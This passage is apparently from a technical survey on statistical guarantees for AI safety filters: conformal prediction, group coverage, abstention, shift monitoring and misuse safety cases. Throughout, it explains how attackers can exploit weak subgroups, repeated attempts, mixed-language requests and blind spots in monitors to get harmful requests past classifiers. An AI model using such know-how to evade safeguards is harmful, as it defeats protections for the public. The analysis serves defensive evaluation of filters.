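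Now consider raising the amount for one group very slightly. This saves 1 − α for each member of the group above its threshold and costs α for each member below. At the minimum the savings and costs must cancel, which happens when a share α of the group lies above. The same argument applies to every group on the list, so the balance holds in all of them at once, however much they overlap. (Scores exactly at the threshold complicate this a little.)

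To extend this balance from the calibration examples to the new input, Gibbs and colleagues include the new input in the regression with the score it would have under each possible label. The fit then treats the new input exactly like the calibration examples, so the balance extends to it by exchangeability. They also give an algorithm that avoids running a separate regression for every possible score.

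With 50 languages and 20 topics, the method fits 70 amounts, while calibrating every combination separately would need 1,000 thresholds. If the scores vary continuously, coverage in a group can exceed the target by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share, where n is the number of calibration examples. For a group with a 2% share, this limit is 35 percentage points with 10,000 calibration examples and 3.5 points with 100,000. Excess coverage doesn't break the guarantee, but it leads to larger sets or more blocked requests. A randomized version of the method achieves the target coverage exactly.

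The saving comes with a weaker guarantee, which holds for each language and each topic but not for each combination. For example, an attacker might send only Swahili requests about chemistry. If every weight is the sum of a language part and a topic part, the weights for Swahili chemistry and English cooking have the same total as the weights for Swahili cooking and English chemistry. This attacker gives zero weight to every combination except Swahili chemistry, so the weight for Swahili chemistry would have to be zero too. The class therefore doesn't contain this attacker, and the developer would have to add Swahili chemistry as a separate group.

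#### Attackers who look before they choose

The guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues holds on average over calibration sets, for any reweighting fixed in advance. An attacker who can probe the deployed filter chooses the reweighting after calibration. With many groups, some will have thresholds that are too lenient by chance, and such an attacker will look for those groups.

Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves a guarantee that suits this case better. It holds for all groups simultaneously, given the calibration set that the developer actually has. The method is also simpler: it runs the quantile regression once on held-out data and leaves the new input out. Let d be the number of groups, p the share of a given group and n the number of calibration examples. With probability at least 1 − 3 log₂(n) e⁻ᵗ, the error rate in every group is at most

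α + c × [√(αK/p) + K/p], where K = (d ln n + t)/n.

Here t sets the confidence level and c is a constant that Duchi doesn't specify. If c were 1, then with ten groups, 100,000 examples, a 5% target and 95% confidence, the limit would be about 8.7% for a group that makes up a tenth of the population and about 17% for one that makes up a fiftieth.

If the groups don't overlap, separate calibration may do better. A group with 2% of the population has 2,000 of the 100,000 examples. With the 5% risk of failure divided among the ten groups, Vovk's simple formula gives an error bound of 8.6%. So the regression seems worthwhile mainly when groups overlap or there are too many combinations to calibrate separately.

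Duchi also shows that his bounds are close to the best possible. Any method that sets a threshold as a function of the input must, for some distributions, miss its target by an amount that shrinks with n at the same rate as his bounds, apart from logarithmic factors. He notes that the method of Gibbs and colleagues appears to obtain better coverage but can take more computation. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the simpler regression fell noticeably short of its target when the number of fitted amounts was 5% to 10% of the number of examples, while their method stayed close to the target.

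### Sequences that an adversary chooses

All the methods so far assume that future inputs resemble the calibration set, at least within groups or after reweighting. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. Its method makes predictions one at a time on data that an adversary may choose, and it needs no separate calibration set. It guarantees that the share of errors over the sequence will be close to the target, both overall and within each group on a list. The groups may overlap, and the guarantee also holds among predictions that used the same threshold. Earlier, *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) studied means, moments and prediction intervals in this setting.

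A simple rule for a single group shows how such a promise is possible at all. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the filter flags a request if its score is at least t, which also starts between 0 and 1. Choose a step size η. After each harmful request that gets through, lower t by η(1 − α). After each harmful request that the filter catches, raise t by ηα. The threshold can't fall much below 0, because at that point the filter flags everything and there are no more misses. Adding up the steps over T harmful requests gives

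miss rate ≤ α + (1 + η)/(ηT),

whatever the attacker sends. With η = 0.05 and a 5% target, the limit is 7.1% after 1,000 harmful requests but 26% after 100. If each group has its own threshold, T counts only the harmful requests in that group, so in a rare language the promise means little for a long time.

For a safety filter, the harder requirement is that someone must supply the true labels afterwards, because these methods learn from their mistakes. Learning this way works well for forecasting tomorrow's temperature, which will be measured anyway. But a harmful request that gets past a filter looks just like the harmless requests that passed, unless someone reviews it.

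The guarantee also covers only the average miss rate. Under the simple rule with a 5% target, 19 catches raise the threshold by as much as one miss lowers it. An attacker can therefore send 19 blatant requests for each subtle one that gets through, and the miss rate will stay at 5%. Having to send blatant requests hardly deters an attacker if there is no penalty for them, but a developer could ban accounts that send them.

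### Results with language models

Researchers have tested group guarantees on language models mostly for factual accuracy, with no adversary choosing the inputs. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) studied a filter that deletes doubtful claims from a model's answer. In one test, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and the goal was to leave at most three false claims in each biography after filtering.

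With a single threshold, the error rate depended on how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. The reweighting method, with groups defined by page views, kept the rate close to the target at every level of popularity by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. The smallest group made up 1.5% of the data, or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration examples.

On medical questions, a strict guarantee left little text. At a 90% probability of no unsupported claims, the filter kept 24% of claims on average, or 39% after the team improved the scores. The team therefore let the guaranteed probability vary by question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims. One answer about the shingles vaccine lost nearly all its text at 90% but kept almost all of it at 63%. The guaranteed probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured ones. This is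 a sensible compromise for a reader who can look up the rest. It would suit a filter against weapons requests much less well, because attackers would choose the requests with the weakest guarantee.

The mix of questions also changes over time. *CoFact* (Hu et al., 2026) bounds the gap between the actual and intended rates of false claims under such drift. The bound approaches zero as the numbers of rounds and calibration samples grow.

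*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the reweighting approach to a model that produces several candidate answers. The aim is to keep a set of answers that includes at least one correct answer. In most of the paper's tests, the threshold varies smoothly with an estimate of the question's difficulty. The table gives the coverage in the worst group for a single threshold, ordinary quantile regression and the paper's most cautious method.

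| Task | Target | Single threshold | Quantile regression | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 90% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 89.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95% | 79.9% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 70% | 49.3% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| Image captions (Flickr8k) | 97% | 85.2% | 94.5% | 95.2% |

The single threshold came within about 1.5 percentage points of the target overall on every task, so none of these failures showed in the average. On the three real tasks, most of the improvement came from letting the threshold vary at all, and Ye and colleagues' extra correction added less than one point. This fits Duchi's finding that plain quantile regression is nearly optimal. On school mathematics, the worst group still fell about six points short of the target. One likely reason is that the guarantee covers smooth reweightings by difficulty, whereas the test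 split the questions into five separate bins.

#### Splitting by the classifier's verdict

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, divided a safety classifier's inputs by the classifier's own verdict, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses something harmful, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. For each verdict, they trained a small linear model, called a probe, on the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that the verdict agrees with the written policy of the company using the classifier. The system reverses the verdict if the estimate is below one half.

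Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers (Llama-Guard-3, WildGuard and Beaver) on two data sets. A language model applied the policy to produce the reference labels. Agreement with these labels rose in all six combinations of classifier and data set. The largest gain was Beaver's, from 78.7% to 92.0%, and the smallest was WildGuard's, from 93.2% to 94.5%. The system caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed. Over-blocking fell in three combinations and rose by up to 7 percentage points in the other three. Separate probes beat a single shared one in all 60 paired comparisons. When the results were scored against human labels, average agreement improved in four of the six combinations.

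These improvements were measured, but they come with no guarantee for future inputs. The probe for "safe" verdicts also estimates the share of passed items that are harmful, not the miss rate, and that share depends on how many of the incoming requests are harmful. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and passes nearly all harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, about one "safe" verdict in 20,000 is wrong. If half of all requests are harmful, about one in 21 is wrong. An attacker can therefore raise this share just by sending more harmful requests, which would not affect calibration by true label.

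Sandoval and Topcu therefore also used the probes to monitor traffic for changes. They gradually mixed in items from a harm category absent from the probes' training data, until it made up 30% of the traffic. With Llama-Guard-3, the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. By that point about 420 items from the category would have arrived. On clean traffic, the monitor raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs. After an alarm, people or a model must label new examples so that the probes can be retrained. Retraining restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels. When several new categories arrived one after another, two of the five sequences ended with a category that the monitor did not detect.

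### Someone has to name the groups

One objection to these guarantees is that they protect only the groups that somebody thought of. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) raises this objection to the work of Gibbs and colleagues, since the right class of reweightings is typically unknown. The shifts in that study's image collections were hard to define, so the comparison used a very general class of smooth functions. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Response* that simple linear models miss complex group structures.

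Ye and colleagues compared three ways of describing the trivia questions, all with a 70% coverage target. Coverage in the worst group was 53.2% when the threshold depended on how much the model's answers varied, 57.4% when it depended on the highest loss that a separate scoring model gave any of the answers, and 69.2% when it depended on a two-group split that combined both. The two-group split had an advantage because the test used the same two groups, and an attacker would have no reason to stick to them.

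Some weak groups, such as languages, are easy to guess. A developer can also list many overlapping groups, though the data needed grows roughly with their number. For very general classes, where no exact guarantee is possible, Gibbs and colleagues can still estimate the coverage under any particular reweighting. In their simulated example, the estimates matched the measured coverage. This lets a developer check for a weakness before release, but only one they already suspect.

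A guarantee for a group also requires the filter to identify which requests belong to that group. If a program detects the language, the guarantee for Swahili covers only the requests that the program labels as Swahili. If an attacker mixes Swahili and English in one request, the filter may apply the English threshold to it.

A filter can meet its error limit for a named group and still do badly on part of that group. The earlier bound, error rate divided by share, applies within a group as well. Suppose a language accounts for 2% of harmful requests and one topic accounts for 5% of those, or 0.1% of the total. A 1% limit on the overall miss rate allows the filter to miss every request on that topic in that language. With a 1% limit for the language, it can miss at most 20% of them. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who finds the topic could still succeed up to 20 times as often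 as the limit for the language suggests.

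## The case against relying on any average when inputs are chosen

Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs the filter to fail only once. Critics of average guarantees therefore think an error rate over random inputs measures the wrong thing, whether the population is all traffic or one named group. They would ask how hard it is for an attacker to find an error, and the error rate is a poor guide to that. If one harmful request in a million gets through, an attacker who guesses at random will need about a million tries, but one who has some idea where the errors lie may need very few. Gilmer and colleagues cite an artificial data set on which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the classifier's error rate was below one in 100 million.

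### Free choice of the starting input

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by how freely they can choose inputs. The most constrained attacker receives a random input and can make only undetectable changes to it. The pirate streaming a boxing match has more freedom. Other attackers can build an input from scratch, as long as it looks real to a human or carries a payload such as working malware. The least constrained can send any input, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers were limited to undetectable changes and found no compelling example, although more than fifty papers had studied roughly that case.

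In another of their examples, cameras compare visitors' faces with a list of banned people, and a banned group wants to get any one of its members inside. The group can send whichever member the system recognises worst. Its chance of success depends on how reliably the system recognises that member, and the average recognition rate hardly matters.

If attackers settle on a method before the defender builds the classifier, that method defines a distribution of inputs that the defender can sample. But attackers often see the classifier before choosing a method, and if their method depends on the classifier, the defender has no fixed distribution to sample.

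Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors' presumption that more errors on ordinary test data make a system less secure. He argues that the number of errors is often irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. He would choose between classifiers by estimating how often attackers are present, since it is too optimistic to assume they never are and too pessimistic to assume they always are. In one comparison, a defended image classifier made more errors than an undefended one on ordinary images but fewer under attack, so it was the better choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of the inputs.

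That threshold assumes all errors are equally harmful. Even if only one input in 1,000 is an attack, the defended classifier is the better choice when an error under attack is more than about 76 times as harmful as an ordinary one. This seems likely for a weapons filter. Goodfellow's approach still uses averages, but one of them is an error rate under attack, which a developer can estimate only for attacks that somebody has tried.

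### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt gets through with probability r, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of N attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − r)^N.

If a classifier misses 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% for 100 independent attempts and 95% for 300. To keep that chance below 5% for 100 attempts, the miss rate would have to be about 0.05%.

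The formula requires a new random harmful request each time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats this case separately from repeated attempts at the same request. Which case applies depends on what the attacker wants. A troll who would accept any objectionable answer can ask about something different each time, but someone who needs one particular answer has to keep trying versions of the same request, which tend to succeed or fail together.

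The table compares the two cases at an average miss rate of 1%. It also includes an attacker who resends an identical input to a filter with no randomness. For versions of one request, the calculation assumes that each request's chance of getting through follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, so a few requests get through easily and most hardly ever do.

| Attempts | New random request each time | Versions of one request | Identical input each time |
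|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

A pattern like the one in the middle column appears in real data. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attempts at mathematics problems and at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For any single problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all problems or prompts usually fell only as a power law, because many had very low success rates. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not have this tail of hard items, and its average did not follow a power law.

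Correlated errors therefore delay an attacker's first success. But in every column, the expected number of misses in 100 attempts is one, so correlated errors come in bunches. An attacker who has found an error can also send the same input again.

Bans and query limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban users the first time they try to upload a prohibited image. If a filter with a 1% miss rate bans an account at the first request it catches, each account gives the attacker a 1% chance of getting a request through. The attacker then needs 100 accounts for a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the protection depends on how much accounts cost.

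Strict bans also affect harmless users. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. Banning at the third flag lowers this user's risk of a ban to 8%, but it raises the attacker's chance of success to 3% per account. Bans don't stop 100 people who each try once, or attackers who can practise on their own copy of the classifier.

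### Robust conformal prediction

One technical reply is to build prediction sets that still contain the true label after an attacker has altered the input. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, give the guarantee in this form:

P(the set for x′ contains the true label, for every x′ in B(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

Here x is a new random input and B(x) contains every permitted alteration of it, such as all images within a fixed distance of the original. The ordinary conformal prediction set for x contains its true label with probability at least 1 − α, because x is exchangeable with the calibration examples. The robust set for any permitted alteration of x includes every label in that ordinary set.

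The second step is the difficult one, because the method has only the altered input. For each label, it calculates a lower limit on the original input's score and keeps the label if this limit is at most the threshold q. Suppose q is 0.62 and an attacker raised the true label's score from 0.60 to 0.70. An ordinary set would leave the label out. If the method can prove that no permitted alteration moves a score by more than 0.15, it uses the lower limit of 0.55 and keeps the label. The same allowance applies to wrong labels, so the sets grow. Computing these limits used to take around 10,000 noisy copies of each image, but Zargarbashi and Bojchevski use about 150.

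The guarantee does not cover an adversary who chooses the starting input x. The words "for every" apply only to alterations of an x drawn at random. With α at 5%, the sets for up to 5% of starting inputs may leave out the true label, in some cases even without any alteration. An attacker who can choose freely will start from one of these inputs. By the e/d bound, these inputs could include every harmful request in a language that accounts for 2% of the total. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about the usual measure of adversarial robustness, which takes the worst case over alterations but an average over starting inputs.

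Two related methods also begin with a random draw. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, calibrate on inputs they have attacked. Coverage changes steadily with the strength of the calibration attack, so a developer can pick a strength that keeps coverage near the target over a range of real attacks. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) saves computation by using a single noisy copy of each input, but its guarantee is an average over the random noise, and an adversary could break it if the noise were fixed.

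A developer could close part of the gap by calibrating robust sets separately for each category. Both steps of the argument still work within a category, so the guarantee would cover attackers who choose among the named categories and then alter the input within the limit, provided the alteration doesn't move the input into another category. This condition is met if the category is the true label and the alteration leaves it unchanged, but when the categories are languages, the earlier problem of misread requests returns.

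### Letting the classifier decline

The other technical reply drops all limits on the inputs and lets the classifier abstain. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) first explain why a classifier that must always answer cannot have any guarantee against arbitrary inputs. Some inputs are unlike anything in the training data. For example, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes. An adversary who has found a single error can also repeat it until the test set contains nothing else, which raises the error rate to 100% however accurate the classifier was on random inputs.

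Abstention alone is not enough, because an input that causes an error may look perfectly ordinary. Thousands of near-copies of it are suspicious, but only to someone who sees them together. The classifier therefore has to look at the test inputs, without their labels, before it decides which ones to answer. The procedure is:

1. The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples drawn at random.
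2. Chance draws n ordinary test inputs. An adversary who knows h, the data and the whole algorithm replaces as many of them as they like with anything they like.
3. The learner sees the resulting test inputs without labels and decides which to answer and which to decline.

The Rejectron algorithm assumes that the true labels follow some rule in a known class, such as all linear classifiers, and that h comes from the same class and fits the training data perfectly. In each round, it searches the class for a rival classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on enough of the still-accepted test inputs to make up more than a share ε of the whole test set. It then rejects every input on which the two disagree. It stops when no such rival is left.

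The error guarantee follows from the stopping rule. The true rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training data. If h had accepted and misclassified more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the true rule would be a rival and the algorithm would not have stopped. Needless rejections are rare because the algorithm never rejects a training example, and ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

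Let d be the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the adversary does, the share of test inputs that the classifier answers wrongly and the share of the original test inputs that it would decline are both at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂(2n)) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

A linear classifier with nine features has a VC dimension of 10. With 100,000 training examples, 100,000 test inputs and δ at 5%, ε* is about 5.9%.

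This guarantee holds even if the adversary replaces the entire test set. But it limits only the share of errors, and 5.9% of 100,000 test inputs is 5,900 errors. If the batch contains 100 attacks, all of them could succeed without violating the guarantee. Rejectron therefore protects against an adversary who floods a system with copies of one error, as a spammer might, but gives no assurance against someone who needs only one attack to succeed.

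#### What abstention costs

The guarantee limits abstentions only for ordinary inputs. If many people start using a chatbot in a new language, the classifier may abstain on all their requests, and somebody has to review or block them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a classifier could harm some groups by abstaining more often for them, and that its designers could use abstention as an excuse not to collect representative data. They advise against the method for tasks such as guessing gender from photographs, where commercial classifiers have been very inaccurate for people with dark skin.

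The method also needs more data than ordinary learning. The error limit for a classifier that faces only random inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. This method's limit shrinks with the square root of d/n, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this rate is the best possible in general, and that the learner needs many test inputs as well as many training examples. A chatbot can't wait for a batch of test inputs because it has to answer within seconds. The researchers suggest using the method after the fact, for instance by running a detector for offensive images once a day and inspecting the images it declines to classify.

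Finally, the true rule must stay the same and belong to the class. If the best rule in the class errs on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee that the error rate on test inputs and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs will both be below about 3.5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simple version on handwritten letters. Half of the 48,000 test images were ordinary, and the rest were near-copies of eight images that a classifier had misclassified, one for each letter. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides when to abstain without using the test set as a whole, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% on this test set. Their version trained a second model to distinguish training images from test images, and abstained on images that the second model classified as test images. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and abstained on few ordinary letters.

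#### Rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled data set, and finding that rule is computationally intractable even for very simple classes of rules. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster methods by letting the learner reject the whole test set. If the learner accepts, its error rate on the test distribution must be at most ε. It must also accept whenever the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, which rules out a learner that always rejects.

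The basic method compares simple statistics of the two sets, such as means and correlations, and rejects if any differ too much. It is efficient for several classes, including linear classifiers, when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as the normal distribution. If a filter used this method, an attacker who sent enough strange inputs could make it reject everybody's requests.

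Rejecting whole test sets is in general no easier than declining single inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed how to convert any efficient learner that rejects whole test sets into one that declines single inputs. A learner that rejects a test set has, in effect, distinguished test inputs from training inputs. The conversion uses this ability to divide the inputs into regions and declines the regions that contain almost only test inputs. Without assumptions about the training distribution, both tasks are therefore probably intractable, even for linear classifiers. They become feasible for linear classifiers if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

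Assumptions about the training distribution also help. With them, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues found much faster abstaining learners for several richer classes (*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, 2026). But the limit on these learners' error grows quickly when no rule fits the data perfectly. If the learner may decline 10% of ordinary inputs, and the best rule errs on 1% of training inputs and 1% of test inputs, the limit on wrong answers is 21% plus a small term. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a different standard for the error of such learners and proves that meeting it is at least as hard as ordinary learning without a perfect rule.

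#### Abstaining in a stream

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a version of the problem in which inputs arrive one at a time, as chatbot requests do, and an adversary can insert any number of inputs into a random stream. The learner is penalized for wrong answers and for abstaining on random inputs, but not for abstaining on inserted ones. The original algorithms for general classes required knowledge of the distribution of the random inputs. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, removed this requirement for adversaries who fix their insertions in advance. Their method also handles adversaries who react to the learner if the class has enough structure, as linear classifiers do. It is still unknown whether a learner can handle such adversaries without knowing the distribution for every class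 with a finite VC dimension.

They also prove a lower limit on wrong answers and needless abstentions combined. For any α between 0 and 1, some adversary can force any learner that doesn't know the distribution to make an expected T^α/32 wrong answers or T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions over T inputs, even for a very simple class. With a million inputs and α at one half, that is about 31 wrong answers or 500 needless abstentions. These are tiny shares of the stream and acceptable for most applications, but 31 wrong answers would be far too many if one is enough to do serious damage.

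### Watching live traffic for a shift

None of these bounds is informative for a large neural network, because its VC dimension is far too high. Developers can still monitor a deployed classifier for signs that its inputs have changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that needs no labels. It compares the distribution of the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with that of a reference sample, and raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold.

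Leong ran the monitor 800 times across four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 shifted ones, most of which came from harmful prompts. The monitor detected 694 of the 800 shifts (86.8%), where a detection counted only if the monitor raised no alarm before the switch or on a separate stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, detection took 39.7 inputs on average. The delay varied with the classifier and the kind of shift. When the prompts changed to Singlish, it averaged 32 inputs for a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and 94 for Llama Guard 3.

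False alarms occurred on 2% to 9.5% of the streams without a shift, depending on the classifier. When Leong used more varied harmless prompts with the DeBERTa classifier, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the varied prompts brought it down to 2.6%.

The detection rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the test traffic switched completely from harmless to shifted prompts. Leong says the test measures how well the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. In a simulation with the DeBERTa classifier, the monitor detected at least 80% of shifts only when shifted inputs made up 20% or more of the traffic. Detectors that add up small deviations over time reached that detection rate when shifted inputs made up 4% of the traffic, after about 900 inputs, but it is unclear how often they would raise false alarms on varied traffic. Attacks that make up one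 request in 1,000 are far below both levels.

Inputs that already fool the classifier are even harder to detect. Leong streamed 22 harmful inputs that the DeBERTa classifier had scored as safe, and a monitor on that classifier detected them in only 2 of 40 runs. Nearly all of these inputs had scores close to those of harmless prompts, so a monitor that uses only the scores had little basis for telling them apart. A monitor on Llama Guard 3, which scored most of the same inputs as harmful, detected them in 14 of 40 runs.

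Leong also tried to repair prediction sets after an alarm. The sets were meant to contain the true label 90% of the time, but when the prompts changed to paraphrases of harmful ones, coverage fell to between 17.5% and 39.5%, depending on the classifier. Part of this loss occurred because the calibration examples were all harmless and the shifted ones all counted as harmful, so calibrating separately for each true label would have helped. Reweighting the calibration examples to resemble the new traffic raised coverage to 78.5% for the DeBERTa classifier, but by no more than 1.5 percentage points for the other three. For those three, the model that estimated the weights could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly, so every calibration example got the same minimum weight.

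### Effort as a measure

If an error rate is the wrong measure, a developer can instead report how hard people tried to get past the filter and whether they succeeded. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how to turn such results into an estimate of risk. The developer first estimates the risk without the AI system, based on how long novices would take to cause the harm in other ways and how willing they would be to spend that time. The developer then estimates the risk with the system deployed, which depends on how long users would have to search for ways around its safeguards, and subtracts the first estimate from the second to find the risk that the system adds.

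The number of hours testers need to find errors has an advantage over error rates because it reflects how easy the errors are to find. It also accounts for attackers choosing their inputs, since the testers choose theirs too.

The result is still a statistical estimate. Suppose 100 testers each spend 30 hours and none succeeds. If they are a random sample of some population, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of that population would succeed in 30 hours, so up to about 30 out of 1,000 such people could. The 3% is also an average, over people instead of requests. Real attackers select themselves, and may be more skilled or more patient than paid testers.

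Those 3,000 hours without success imply a rate of fewer than one success per 1,000 hours only if success is equally likely in every hour. People who learn as they go will do better in their hundredth hour than in their first, so a test that stops at 30 hours gives little information about someone willing to spend a year. Better methods of attack can also make an old result obsolete, even if the filter hasn't changed.

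Effort spent without success also measures only the effort needed for the first success. If it takes 1,000 hours to find a hole in the filter and the finder publishes it, the next person needs only a few minutes. The total harm then depends on how quickly the developer notices and closes the hole, which a test of the filter alone does not measure.

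## Can any guarantee cover every subgroup an adversary might choose?

Statisticians have proved that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can certify a low error rate for every possible subgroup at once from labelled data alone. Such a certificate would resolve much of the disagreement about averages, named groups and adversaries, because nobody would have to guess which groups attackers will look for. The theorems do not apply to certificates that rely on assumptions about the data.

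### A limit at every single input

The strongest guarantee would limit the error rate at each input separately. Vovk, adapting a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that only an uninformative method can achieve this. If the error limit α must hold for every possible distribution, and no single input has positive probability, as with continuous measurements, then at almost every input the prediction set must include each label with probability at least 1 − α.

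The proof works because data can't rule out unusual behaviour at a point nobody has sampled. Suppose a method with a 5% limit leaves out the label "harmful" 10% of the time at the inputs in some region. We can shrink the region until it contains only one input in ten million, so the chance that any of 10,000 calibration examples falls in it is at most 0.1%. Now suppose a second world is identical to the first except that every input in the region is harmful. The calibration data look the same in both worlds unless an example falls in the region, so in the second world the method still leaves out "harmful" at least 9.9% of the time in the region. Each of these omissions is an error, so the method breaks the 5% limit. A method that keeps the limit in every possible world therefore can't leave out either label more than 5% of the time.

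For a safety classifier with two labels and a 5% limit, each label is missing from the prediction set at most 5% of the time. The expected size of the set is therefore at least 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9 out of 2, and at least 90% of the time the set contains both labels, which means the classifier answers "either". By the same argument, a filter that can only flag or pass must flag every input at least 95% of the time, including the harmless ones, to keep its miss rate at or below 5% at every input.

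Vovk also shows that the bound cannot be tightened. A method that ignores the input and outputs all labels with probability 95% and no labels with probability 5% meets the error limit for every input, although its answers are useless.

Assumptions about the data can remove the impossibility. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the impossibility from classical results about hypothesis tests and contrasts it with ordinary linear regression. If the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise with constant variance, the textbook 95% prediction interval has exactly 95% coverage at every input, including unobserved ones. This is possible because the linear model specifies how observations at other inputs relate to the outcome at a new one. No comparable model of harmful requests is believable,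 and attackers would benefit from looking for inputs where such a model fails.

### Every subgroup above a given size

A limit on the error rate at every input may be more than anyone needs. Barber and colleagues therefore studied a weaker guarantee, which limits the error rate to α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share d of the population, however it is defined. Holding the overall error rate to α × d is one way to achieve this, by the e/d bound explained earlier. For example, 99.5% coverage overall guarantees at least 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population.

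This is a crude solution because it protects each subgroup by assuming that all the errors fall inside it. One might expect a cleverer method to do better, but Barber and colleagues proved that essentially none can. Their theorem is about numerical predictions, where a longer interval means a vaguer prediction. Let L(1 − a) be the shortest average length with which someone who knew the true distribution could achieve overall coverage of 1 − a. If a method keeps the promise for every distribution, and no single input has a positive probability, its average length is at least

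the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαd).

At c = 1 this is L(1 − αd), the length that the crude solution needs even with perfect knowledge of the distribution. Smaller values of c describe a randomized variant. With α at 5%, d at one tenth and c at one half, this variant aims for 99.75% overall coverage but outputs an empty set 2.6% of the time. It still gives 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population, but it isn't much of an improvement on the crude solution.

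The main step of Barber and colleagues' proof also works for labels. It shows that a method that protects every large enough set of inputs must also protect every large enough set of input-label pairs. They draw a very long list of pairs, M from inside such a set and M from outside it. No input appears twice on the list, so the input alone determines whether a listed pair belongs to the set. The guarantee must therefore hold for the set when the population consists only of this list. It must also hold for the set in the real population, because a sample from the list is almost indistinguishable from a sample of the real population. The two differ only if some pair is drawn twice, which has probability at most n²/M for n calibration examples. With n = 10,000 and M = one trillion, that bound is 0.01%, and a longer list makes it arbitrarily small.

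The protected sets can therefore include the classifier's own mistakes. Suppose the calibration set is so large that the classifier makes practically the same mistakes whichever examples it contains. One protected set then consists of all these mistakes plus enough correctly classified inputs to make up a share d of all inputs. If the overall error rate is e, the error rate in this set is e/d, and the promise requires it to be at most α. So e can be at most α × d, the same limit that the crude solution requires.

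A safety filter's overall miss rate must be at most 0.001% to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% in every subgroup that makes up a thousandth of harmful requests. This takes at least 99,999 harmful calibration examples, because n must be at least 1/α − 1. With only that many, a single harmless request mislabelled as harmful could force the filter to block a large part of its traffic.

### Families of subgroups with limited complexity

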